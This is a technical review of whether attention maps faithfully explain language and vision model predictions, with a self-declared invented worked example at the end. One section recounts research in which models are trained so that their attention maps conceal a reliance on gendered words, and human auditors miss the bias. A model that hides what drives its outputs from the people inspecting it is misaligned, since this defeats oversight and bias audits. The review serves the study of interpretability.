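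Most of the early debate concerned recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a simple classifier turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one attention map, which should make attention easier to interpret than in a transformer with hundreds of heads. However, each hidden state can already contain information from the whole text when it reaches the attention layer.

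### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention and compared the result with two saliency rankings, one based on gradients and the other on leaving out each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, attention's τ averaged about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving words out. If we ignore ties, 0.37 means that attention and gradients ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. In that model, τ between attention and gradients was 0.65, which means about 82% of pairs were in the same order.

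Some of the disagreement could be noise, since a long review has many unimportant words whose order means little. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should have weakened the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out. But those two measures agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. They don't treat either measure as the truth about what matters to the model.

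Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Order in the Court*. They compared five newer methods for scoring words, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with each other and with attention. In the recurrent model, the other methods had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention, which fits the earlier result. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, they had an average τ of only 0.11 with each other and 0.17 with attention rollout. If low agreement were enough to reject attention in DistilBERT, we would have to reject nearly all the alternatives too. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to judge explanations unless they know the true ranking.

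### Other weights, same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 in the text classifiers.

One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The original map highlighted "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same probability. Shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006. The search also found very different weights for many other texts, and these often had almost no overlap with the originals.

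The clearest exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails without them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute this experiment. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged. A film review averages 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single number, so unsurprisingly some other set of weights gives the same number. This does not establish that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. If a review contains both "awful"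 and "dreadful", for example, either word might justify the prediction.

They propose four tests. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights and trains the model again. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) They dropped these datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain a prediction if the model doesn't need attention to make it.

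The second test measures how much attention varies when the same model is trained from eight random starting points. It varied little on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable.

The third test gives the recurrent model's attention weights, held fixed, to a simple model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The fourth test trains a new recurrent model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table lists F1 scores from three of the tests. "Diverted" refers to the model from the fourth test, at the setting whose weights Wiegreffe and Pinter gave to the word-by-word model.

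| Model and weights | IMDB | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned attention | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent, even attention | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Recurrent, diverted attention | 0.905 | 0.815 | 0.690 | 0.938 |
| Word by word, even weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word by word, learned weights from the recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
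| Word by word, diverted weights | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Jain and Wallace's main finding holds under the stricter test on IMDB. The diverted model's attention had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original's, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.69 means no overlap, and the model classified reviews just as well. On Diabetes, diverting the attention this far lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that a trained model can't change its attention as easily as the search for individual texts had suggested.

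The word-by-word results are the best evidence in attention's favour. The recurrent model's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, more than the weights the simple model learned itself. Ordinary training therefore leads attention to informative words. The diverted weights did worse than uniform weights on IMDB and SST, so they evidently highlighted unhelpful words.

But this supports a feature claim, not a use claim. The diverted model attended to words that were little help to the simple model, yet it classified film reviews as well as the original did, so its hidden states must have supplied the information another way. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation in attention.

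### Removing what gets the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard. They asked whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter most to the classifier, rather than the important words. They removed hidden states by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest.

In one group of recurrent models, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. The weights were therefore informative, but in most documents the top sentence wasn't essential. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the document. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough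 to classify it.

They then removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed, and repeated this with other orders. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight did better. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

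The number of removals needed to change a prediction also depended on how much the model mixed information from different words before the attention layer. When a recurrent network had read the whole text, the prediction often stayed the same even after a large fraction of the words were removed. It took fewer removals to change the prediction when each hidden state drew on only a few neighbouring words, and fewer still when there was no mixing. In the models without mixing, attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. This suggests that much of the problem arises before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith tested only text classification, and they acknowledge that counting changed decisions would be too crude for tasks such as translation, where almost anything might alter the output.

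### Why recurrent models tolerate altered attention

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, give a simple explanation. Because the classifier after the attention layer is linear, its score is a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get on their own:

$$z=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

Here $h_i$ is a hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's learned parameters. Suppose a review has three words and each hidden state would score −4.6 on its own, which corresponds to a 0.01 probability of being positive. Any attention weights that sum to one then give a combined score of −4.6. If one word scores −9.2 and the other two score 0, a weight of 0.5 on that word also gives −4.6. Lowering the weight to 0.1 gives −0.92, and the probability rises to 0.28.

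Tutek and Šnajder found that ordinary recurrent models can be close to the first case. In one of their news classifiers, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. They then trained a model whose hidden states had to stay close to the vectors of their own words, which reduced this average to 0.62. Shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while F1 with normal attention fell only from 95.9 to 95.0. On IMDB, making the weights equal lowered F1 by 56.2 points instead of 10.0.

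Adding layers to the ordinary recurrent model had the opposite effect. On IMDB, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer and 1.4 with three. The more a network mixes information between words before the attention layer, the less its answer seems to depend on where that layer attends.

A large drop doesn't prove that the map is faithful. In one anemia classifier with the modified training, giving every word equal weight reduced the F1 score to zero, so the classifier correctly identified none of the positive cases. Changing the weights may have pushed all its scores to the same side of the threshold, which would not tell us which words mattered. Tutek and Šnajder don't consider their modification sufficient and recommend datasets in which people have marked the relevant words.

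### Hiding a feature from the map

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can rely heavily on words that its attention map barely highlights. In one task, a model read short biographies and had to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers chose the data so that gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" were useful clues. BERT's accuracy was 97.2% with these words and 95.0% without them.

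They then trained models to avoid attending to the gendered words. The average share of attention from BERT's classification token to these words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy stayed at 97.2%. BERT could hardly have kept this accuracy without using gender.

Three graduate students looked at attention maps from an ordinary and an altered recurrent model trained on the same task. Based on the maps, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the altered model's. They still rated the altered model's maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary model's, probably because the maps continued to highlight sensible words such as "medicine".

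Information about a word can reach the classifier in several ways. In another task, a recurrent model had to identify a person's gender from a biography. It was still right more than 99% of the time after the researchers removed all remaining attention to the pronouns, because the hidden states of neighbouring words carried the same information. A model that did not mix information between words compensated for small attention weights with word vectors of larger magnitude, which an attention map does not show.

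These models had a training objective that ordinary models lack, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary maps hide anything. It does mean that an auditor can't rule out bias just because a model gives little attention to sensitive words. The auditor would have to change those words and see whether the prediction changes.

### What the explanation is for

Bastings and Filippova observe that most papers in this debate never state who the explanation is for. The implied user is usually a developer who wants to know which words mattered most to a prediction. Their preference for saliency methods, described earlier, assumes that user and purpose. They add that these methods take little compute, and find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

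This argument is persuasive for that user and that purpose, though Neely and colleagues' results make it harder to know which saliency method to trust. Bastings and Filippova also acknowledge that attention could serve other purposes. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with attention maps from a model trained to produce useful ones.

They also ask whether text classification was the right task to study. Attention matters much more in translation than in classifying a single text, so the results for text classifiers may not apply to translation. Some evidence comes from Pruthi and colleagues' English–German model, which needed learned attention to translate well, but not necessarily attention to the words a reader would expect. Replacing learned attention with even attention lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 24.4 to 18.5. But a model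 trained to attend away from the matching source words still scored 23.7, with only a third as much attention on those words as before.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

A transformer uses attention for much of the processing that a recurrent network does before its attention layer. Neely and colleagues compared the two architectures by training models with learned attention and with attention spread evenly over the input. In the MNLI task, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The numbers are accuracy in per cent.

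| Task | Recurrent, learned | Recurrent, even | DistilBERT, learned | DistilBERT, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (two sentences) | 66.7 | 65.9 | 77.9 | 59.9 |
| SNLI (two sentences) | 80.7 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 77.0 |
| IMDB (one review) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 87.9 |

DistilBERT clearly needs its learned attention to compare two sentences, while the recurrent model hardly needs it for any of these tasks, so we can't simply apply the 2019 results to transformers. But making attention uniform in all of DistilBERT's heads is a drastic change, and the result doesn't show whether a particular map explains a particular answer.

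A high weight can also belong to an input that counts against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the most-attended input, which should make the model less confident in its prediction if that input supported it. The model became more confident in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news and 40% on questions about images, where the models included transformers. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and using the sign of the result reduced these failures to between 2% and 6%.

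A restaurant review might praise the service and call the food "horrible garbage". Both phrases may deserve attention, but they support opposite conclusions. Attention weights are always positive, so they can't distinguish support from opposition. The study also found more failures in models with more layers.

Theorists still disagree. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output and report that it plays a causal role in context-dependent language tasks. This supports the claim that the model uses a filtered version of attention, which may not look like the map researchers usually show.

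### Does attention beat a random choice of words?

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They kept the 20% of words that attention ranked highest, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention-based set beat, so a useless ranking should score about 50%.

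In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. When random words from other texts replace the deleted ones, the probability is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

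Attention had a median win rate of 62% under deletion across seven models and four English tasks, and it did worse than random in 4 of the 28 combinations. Gradients had a median of 50% and did worse than random in 14. This is almost the reverse of the 2019 findings, in which gradients were the better guide. The gradient rankings often favoured words like "a" at the start of a sentence. The attention scores were averaged over all layers and heads, so individual heads could do much better or worse.

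How the words are removed sometimes changes the conclusion. For Llama 3.2 on a task that compares two sentences, attention's win rate was 86% when the researchers deleted the other words and 43% when they replaced them. For Qwen on the same task, it was about 77% either way. The wording of the prompt matters too. GPT-2's attention had win rates between 43% and 73% across five prompts for classifying short film reviews. A single faithfulness score for attention would hide these differences.

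Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether explanations that agree with people are more faithful. For three of the models, they compared the highlighted words with words people marked as reasons for the correct answer. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a small correlation, but probably not a strong one. A map that highlights the words a person would choose is therefore poor evidence that the model used those words.

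### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in models that generate text. They tested whether function words help a model carry information from one part of a sentence to the next. They counted punctuation as function words, along with articles and prepositions, and added up to 2 to the attention score of each one, in all layers and heads.

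Average attention to function words rose by 16% to 24% in the models Dangal and Shakya checked, but behaviour hardly improved. GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion parameters showed no significant gain. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. A larger Llama model seemed to get worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour and does not control it.

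The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each Llama result comes from only two random seeds. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only for words five places back, while many of the distances at which behaviour failed to improve were between 40 and 90. The shift was also small in absolute terms, with average attention at these positions in OPT rising from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so one would expect a much larger rise unless function words already had most of the attention in the relevant heads. The same change was also made in every head, so a benefit in a few could have been offset by harm in others.

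Another of their experiments fits their conclusion less well than they suggest. They gave models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the model preferred the right name to the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller Llama model 58.5%. Average attention fell less steeply with distance in OPT than in Llama, so the model with the smaller decline did better, yet Dangal and Shakya regard this result as the opposite of what they would expect from the attention measurements. There is stronger support for their conclusion in the fact that both models improved with distance while their average attention declined, although the spacing between the facts also changed with distance.

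An attention sink also distorted one of the study's measurements. Average attention fell steadily with distance, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens. In the Llama model, it was more than three times as high there as at five tokens. Because of how the researchers chose positions, the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token of the text, where sinks usually occur. They noticed this and excluded that distance. Otherwise, they might have concluded that the model has a special memory for words 100 tokens back.

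### A circuit in which attention changes the answer

Interventions on particular heads give much better evidence that attention affects answers. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used such interventions to study how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

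Information passes through several groups of heads:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Others reach the same result with the induction mechanism described earlier.
2. At the final word, "to", a second group of heads attends to the second "John" and collects this information. It changes the queries of later heads so that they match "John" less well.
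3. The later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

The researchers tested these connections with patching. When they replaced the signal from the second group with the signal from sentences that used other names, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John", and the model's preference for "Mary" weakened. In this case, a change in attention does change the answer. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. It kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

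When the researchers removed the three main name movers together, the preference for "Mary" fell by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. That result alone could have led them to conclude, wrongly, that attention to "Mary" was irrelevant. If intervening on a few heads has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what they attend to.

The attention maps alone would not have been enough to find the circuit. A few other heads also attend strongly to "Mary" but make the model less likely to choose her name. Their maps look much like those of the name movers, so telling them apart requires measuring what the heads write to the residual stream. The analysis covers only one narrow type of sentence, so it doesn't establish what these heads do in ordinary text.

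In a more recent experiment by Shi and colleagues, robot policies almost always failed when their action tokens could not attend to the image. This supports a use claim in another setting, though in less detail.

### Which definitions of explanation does attention meet?

If an explanation only has to be plausible, attention often provides one. It tends to highlight informative words, and the students in Pruthi and colleagues' study found the maps fairly convincing. But maps that concealed the model's use of gender also convinced them, so plausibility is little help to someone auditing a model.

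Attention is also transparent in a modest sense that Wiegreffe and Pinter take from earlier work: people can understand what that part of the model does. An attention weight is easy to understand as the share of a value vector that a head takes. This makes one step of the computation clear, but not the whole prediction.

Attention is unreliable as an explanation that ranks inputs by their importance to a prediction. It usually ranks them better than chance, and it can rank them well when the model mixes little information between words before attention is applied. But even a good ranking would not distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

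Attention clearly fails as an explanation if explanations have to be unique, since a model can give the same answer with very different attention weights. That requirement may be too strict, because a text often contains several sufficient reasons for a prediction. A more reasonable requirement would be that the answer changes when the model can no longer attend to any of those reasons. The recurrent film-review models often fail this test too, because their hidden states carry the same evidence to many positions.

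A causal explanation describes how a component contributes to the answer, and it can include the attention of particular heads. One example is the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. For that circuit, researchers know which tokens the heads attend to, what information they move, and what happens to the answer when the attention changes.

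## How can a claim read from an attention map be tested?

A transformer computes hundreds of attention maps for each input, and a paper has room for only a few. Gato, a DeepMind transformer that plays video games and controls robots, has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Its developers published maps for eight tasks, including Pong and stacking blocks, and wrote that attention clearly tracks the objects that matter. They chose the heads by hand, all from the first layer, where they found the maps easiest to interpret.

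The developers disclose this selection, but a reader can't tell from the figure how much it contributed. Suppose a head that has learned nothing about objects still has a 10% chance of seeming to follow one in a short clip. If the heads are independent, someone who looks through 16 of them has an 81% chance of finding at least one that seems to follow an object. Gato's heads may really track objects, since following a ball through many frames is hard to do by accident. Testing this would require counting how often each head's brightest patch is on the ball, in clips that weren't chosen for how they look.

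Researchers also select which attention maps to examine. *IBDome*, an atlas of data on inflammatory bowel disease, includes models that score disease activity from images of tissue. A pathologist checked whether the models' attention maps highlighted clinically relevant areas, but saw only the maps for the ten most accurate predictions under each scoring system. If the models attend to the same areas when they get the score wrong, the maps don't explain the accuracy, and testing for this requires maps from inaccurate predictions too.

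*Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection* makes a weaker claim about similar maps. In slides of pancreatic cancer, the maps' brightest regions frequently overlapped with the clusters of immune cells that the model had to detect. The paper did not measure this overlap, so it presents the maps only as illustrative examples.

### When a map looks right

People readily accept an attention map as sensible. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained two recurrent networks to decide whether one party in a sentence feels positively or negatively about another. The first learned its attention in the ordinary way, while the second was trained to attend to the words that annotators had marked as reasons. Crowd workers judged the first network's attention a sensible explanation 87.9% of the time and the second's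 93.3%.

Yet even the trained attention was a poor guide to what the network used. Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the network's confidence, then ranked the words by attention. On average, the words ranked above that one held 0.688 of the attention, whereas a random ranking would give 0.5. On a second dataset, where the annotators had marked shorter reasons, the same training lowered this figure to between 0.10 and 0.16, so attention can be both plausible and faithful.

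The workers compared only these two kinds of map, on sentences that both networks had classified correctly. We therefore don't know how often they would have called a random map sensible, which makes it hard to say how impressive 87.9% is.

Medical experts do not always find attention maps helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five experts to sort 200 research articles each by type of study. A transformer suggested a type and highlighted words according to its attention. The transformer was very accurate, but the experts rated the highlighted words at most about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with more than 4 for the model's stated probability.

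The ratings also depended on how the researchers drew the weights. For systematic reviews, the average rating was 2.58 when the weights appeared as background colour and 1.75 as bars under the words. Both drawings show the same kind of information, so such ratings partly measure the figure's design.

A heatmap can mislead doctors even if they don't like it. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-rays with an AI's diagnosis and various kinds of explanation. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. The participants found heatmaps harder to understand than no explanation, yet heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. However, each kind of explanation came with only one wrong diagnosis, so the one shown with a heatmap may have been harder to spot. The heatmaps were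 saliency maps, not attention weights, but a doctor would probably use both in much the same way.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw a saliency map as well. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse.

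The opposite mistake is to reject a model's correct answer because its map looks wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) includes a case in which the AI correctly identified a lesion as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought its attention was on the wrong region, and seven kept their diagnosis of a benign lesion. The researchers selected this case as one of four controversial ones, and the readers might have kept their diagnosis even without seeing the map.

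Sometimes a map is misleading because of the method used to draw it. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, a pathologist found that attention rollout tended to highlight empty background in tissue slides. Two other methods, applied to the same kind of classifier, mostly highlighted areas full of tumour cells. Someone who saw only the rollout maps might have distrusted the classifier without good reason.

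### Deciding in advance what would count

A better test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model attends to similar images" is too vague unless it specifies the kind of similarity. A testable version might be that, on new data, a particular head gives images of the query's class more weight than a simple measure of visual likeness would give them. The researcher should also write down which result would make them give up the claim. Few of the 46 claims about game-playing agents came with anything like this.

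*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for treating explanations as statistical estimates, exempts exploratory work from its rules. This seems right, because looking through hundreds of maps is a good way to find a hypothesis, as it was in the maze study. The same maps should not then serve as evidence for that hypothesis.

The next step is to fix the layer, the head and the rule for choosing examples, using data kept out of the test. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, show what can go wrong otherwise. They trained an image transformer to detect tumours in brain scans and marked the region where its attention exceeded a threshold. They then tested whether average brightness differed between the pixels inside the region and those outside.

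An ordinary test gave a p-value of almost zero for a scan with a tumour, and also for a scan without one. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large when there is no real difference. The calculation was wrong because the model had picked the region using the same pixels. Similarly, the ten tallest people in a room will always be taller than the rest, and a test that ignores how they were picked will give a misleadingly small p-value.

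Shiraishi and colleagues instead calculated how often a difference this large would arise by chance among images for which the model would mark the same region. This gave a p-value of 0.801 for the scan without a tumour. In simulations, the ordinary test and a permutation test both produced too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which requires a smaller p-value when there are more possibilities, controlled false alarms but missed many more real differences.

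Even a correct p-value of this kind can establish only that the marked region of the map differs from its surroundings, not whether the model used that difference.

In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to tissue slides. They compare each highly attended patch with a similar patch of normal tissue, and correct for having selected both. They set the threshold for "highly attended" beforehand or on independent data. They need the correction because each patch exists in only one slide, so it can't be selected on one set of slides and tested on another. A researcher studying an attention head can avoid the problem by choosing the head on one set of images and testing it on another, since the head is available for every input.

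The researcher then scores every query in the test set instead of showing a few. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar with saliency maps of game-playing agents. They add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball in Pong, and repeat this on the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the agent's weights. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, check the agents' behaviour, and repeat the measurements with other saliency methods.

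Following an attention head through training could undermine a claim that its attention pattern explains the model's accuracy. If the pattern appears only after accuracy has stopped rising, it can't have caused the rise.

### What to compare the score with

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake in a BERT model with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated many measurements of its internal activity with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although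 the model had learned nothing.

Correcting for the number of tests removes that result, but some false findings survive the correction. A random network still passes on a good deal of information about its input, so a score can be well above chance without reflecting anything the network learned. A researcher therefore needs several comparisons, which rule out different explanations:

- Shuffling the class labels of the context images leaves the attention weights as they are but breaks any link between weight and class. If the real labels give no higher score than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that the head follows class.
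- An untrained model with the same architecture gives the score that the inputs and architecture can produce on their own. The researcher should search its heads in the same way, since the best of many random heads will also look good.
- Training again from other random starting points reveals whether the pattern is typical of the method. Head 7 in one run has no special connection to head 7 in another, so the search has to start afresh each time.
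- A simple rival builds its own weights from something easy to compute, such as position or visual likeness.

Simple baselines are often the hardest to beat, as the comparison with gene variance showed for Geneformer. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tests explanation maps for a detector of AI-made images, partly by checking whether a map's brightest point falls in the right region. A map of the edges in each picture passed this check 65% of the time, more often than any explanation method that produced a map for all 200 pictures. A map that always marks the centre passed 56% of the time. On a second measure, the best explanation method scored 0.466 and the centre map 0.462.

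### Interventions need controls too

Testing a claim that a model uses certain information also requires an intervention and a baseline to compare its effect with. *HiGATE* describes a model that classifies tissue from the cells in it. When the researchers shuffled the features of the 10% of cells that the model's explanations marked as most important, accuracy fell by 61.3%. Shuffling the features of random cells lowered it by only 18.7%, so the drop depended heavily on which cells they chose.

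Random cells are a useful control, but an explanation can outperform them quite easily. Suppose the important cells were mostly tumour cells. Shuffling randomly chosen tumour cells might then have done just as much damage, and the explanation would have shown only that tumour cells matter, which was already known. A stricter control would shuffle random cells of the same types as the important ones.

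A small effect is also hard to interpret because other heads may compensate, as they did when researchers removed the heads that copy "Mary" into GPT-2's prediction. If an intervention on one head has no effect, the researcher can try removing it together with the heads most likely to compensate.

A report of the test should include its failures: the heads without the pattern, the training runs in which it disappeared, and the queries that the model classified correctly while the head attended elsewhere. It should also include technical failures. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports that one well-known method produced a blank map for every picture because the software gave it no gradients.

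### A worked test

Suppose a model labels an image, the query, after seeing 100 unlabelled context images, as ICRM does. The images all come from one environment, meaning they were collected under the same conditions. Ten of the context images belong to the query's class. All the results in this example are invented.

A researcher compares the model's 48 heads on one set of sequences and picks the head that gives the largest share of its attention weight to the query's class. The share is 0.28 on those sequences and 0.25 on 1,000 new ones, each with one query. A small drop is normal, because the highest score among 48 heads is usually partly due to luck. For simplicity, we assume that the head gives no weight to the query itself.

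| Source of the weights | Share on the query's class |
|---|---|
| Chosen head | 0.25 |
| Even attention | 0.10 |
| Chosen head, with shuffled class labels | 0.10 |
| Best head of an untrained transformer | 0.13 |
| Plain similarity in the image encoder | 0.24 |
| Best head in each of four more training runs | 0.26, 0.23, 0.22, 0.12 |

The claim that the transformer attends more to images of the query's class holds. These images get an average weight of 0.025, three times the average for other images. Shuffling the labels removes the effect, and it is much smaller in the untrained transformer.

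The researcher tested only one head on the new sequences, so they do not need to correct for the other 47. They would need to if they had searched and tested on the same sequences. Even if none of the 48 heads were related to class, an average of 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 of them would pass a 5% test by chance. If the heads were independent, at least one would pass 91% of the time. Three passing heads would therefore be hardly any evidence that the model has heads for recognising classes.

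The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/48, or about 0.001, for each head. A lower threshold requires the researcher to shuffle the labels more times, because the smallest possible p-value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1). As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, 20 shuffles are enough for one test at the 5% level, because 1/21 is about 0.048. Reaching 0.05/48 takes at least 959 shuffles.

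A researcher can correct for the search with less computation by recording the highest score among all 48 heads after each shuffle, then comparing the best head's real score with those maximums. This again needs only about 20 shuffles, and it accounts for heads that behave alike. More shuffles would give a more precise p-value.

To score the image encoder, which condenses each picture for the transformer, the researcher measures how close the query's features are to those of each context image and passes the results through a softmax. They set the softmax's sharpness on the first set of sequences, so that the weights are about as concentrated as the head's. The encoder scores 0.24, which is a serious problem for the similarity claim.

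The head and the encoder give almost the same share to the query's class. The head may well attend to images because they are similar, but that similarity could come entirely from the encoder. The result is therefore no evidence that the transformer's attention has learned a deeper kind of similarity. If the encoder and transformer were trained together, the model as a whole could still have learned it.

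A closer comparison could still support part of the stronger claim. For each context image of the query's class, the researcher finds an image of another class that is equally similar to the query by the encoder's measure. If the head consistently gives more weight to the image from the query's class, it is responding to something that the encoder's similarity measure doesn't capture.

### Which images does the model use?

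To test the use claim, the researcher replaces some of the context images with new images of other classes from the same environment, keeping the context at 100 images. The next table shows the resulting loss of accuracy, again with invented numbers.

| Images replaced | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The ten most attended | 3.0 |
| The ten of the query's class | 3.0 |
| Ten random images of other classes | 0.2 |
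| The five most attended of the query's class | 1.5 |
| Five random images of the query's class | 1.5 |

The model's answers clearly depend on images like those the head attends to. But replacing the ten images of the query's class, chosen without looking at attention, harms the answers as much as replacing the attended images. The first and third rows alone therefore don't show that attention found the images that matter.

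This second result is less informative than it seems. The context holds only ten images of the query's class, so the researcher can't choose among them. If eight of them are also among the ten most attended, the replacements in the first two rows are almost the same, so their results would probably be similar whatever the model was doing.

The last two rows avoid this problem because they compare images within the class. Replacing the five that get the most attention does no more harm than replacing five at random. The use claim therefore holds for images of the query's class, but differences in the head's attention among those images add no information about the model. If replacing the five most attended images had caused a loss of 2.5 points and replacing five random ones a loss of 1.5, we would have learned something about the model from the map that we couldn't learn from the class labels.

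Suppose a replacement changes 45 of the 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The net loss is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.5. The true losses from two replacements with the same measured average could therefore differ by a point or more, and the researcher would need more queries to rule this out.

Replacing an image also changes the input to all 48 heads. To test the chosen head, the researcher would block only that head's attention to images of the query's class. If this lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points, the claim that the model relies on this head would have little support, though other heads might be compensating.

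The training runs matter most for the explanation claim. In one run, no head gives more than 0.12 of its attention weight to the query's class. If that model is as accurate as the others, the method doesn't need a head that strongly favours the query's class to succeed.

### Changing the environment but not the class

The feature claim is that the head picks out features of the environment. To test it, the researcher has to change the environment and keep the classes the same. The results so far are not evidence for or against the claim, because every environment in the example contains the same classes, and a head could follow class perfectly without picking up anything about the environment.

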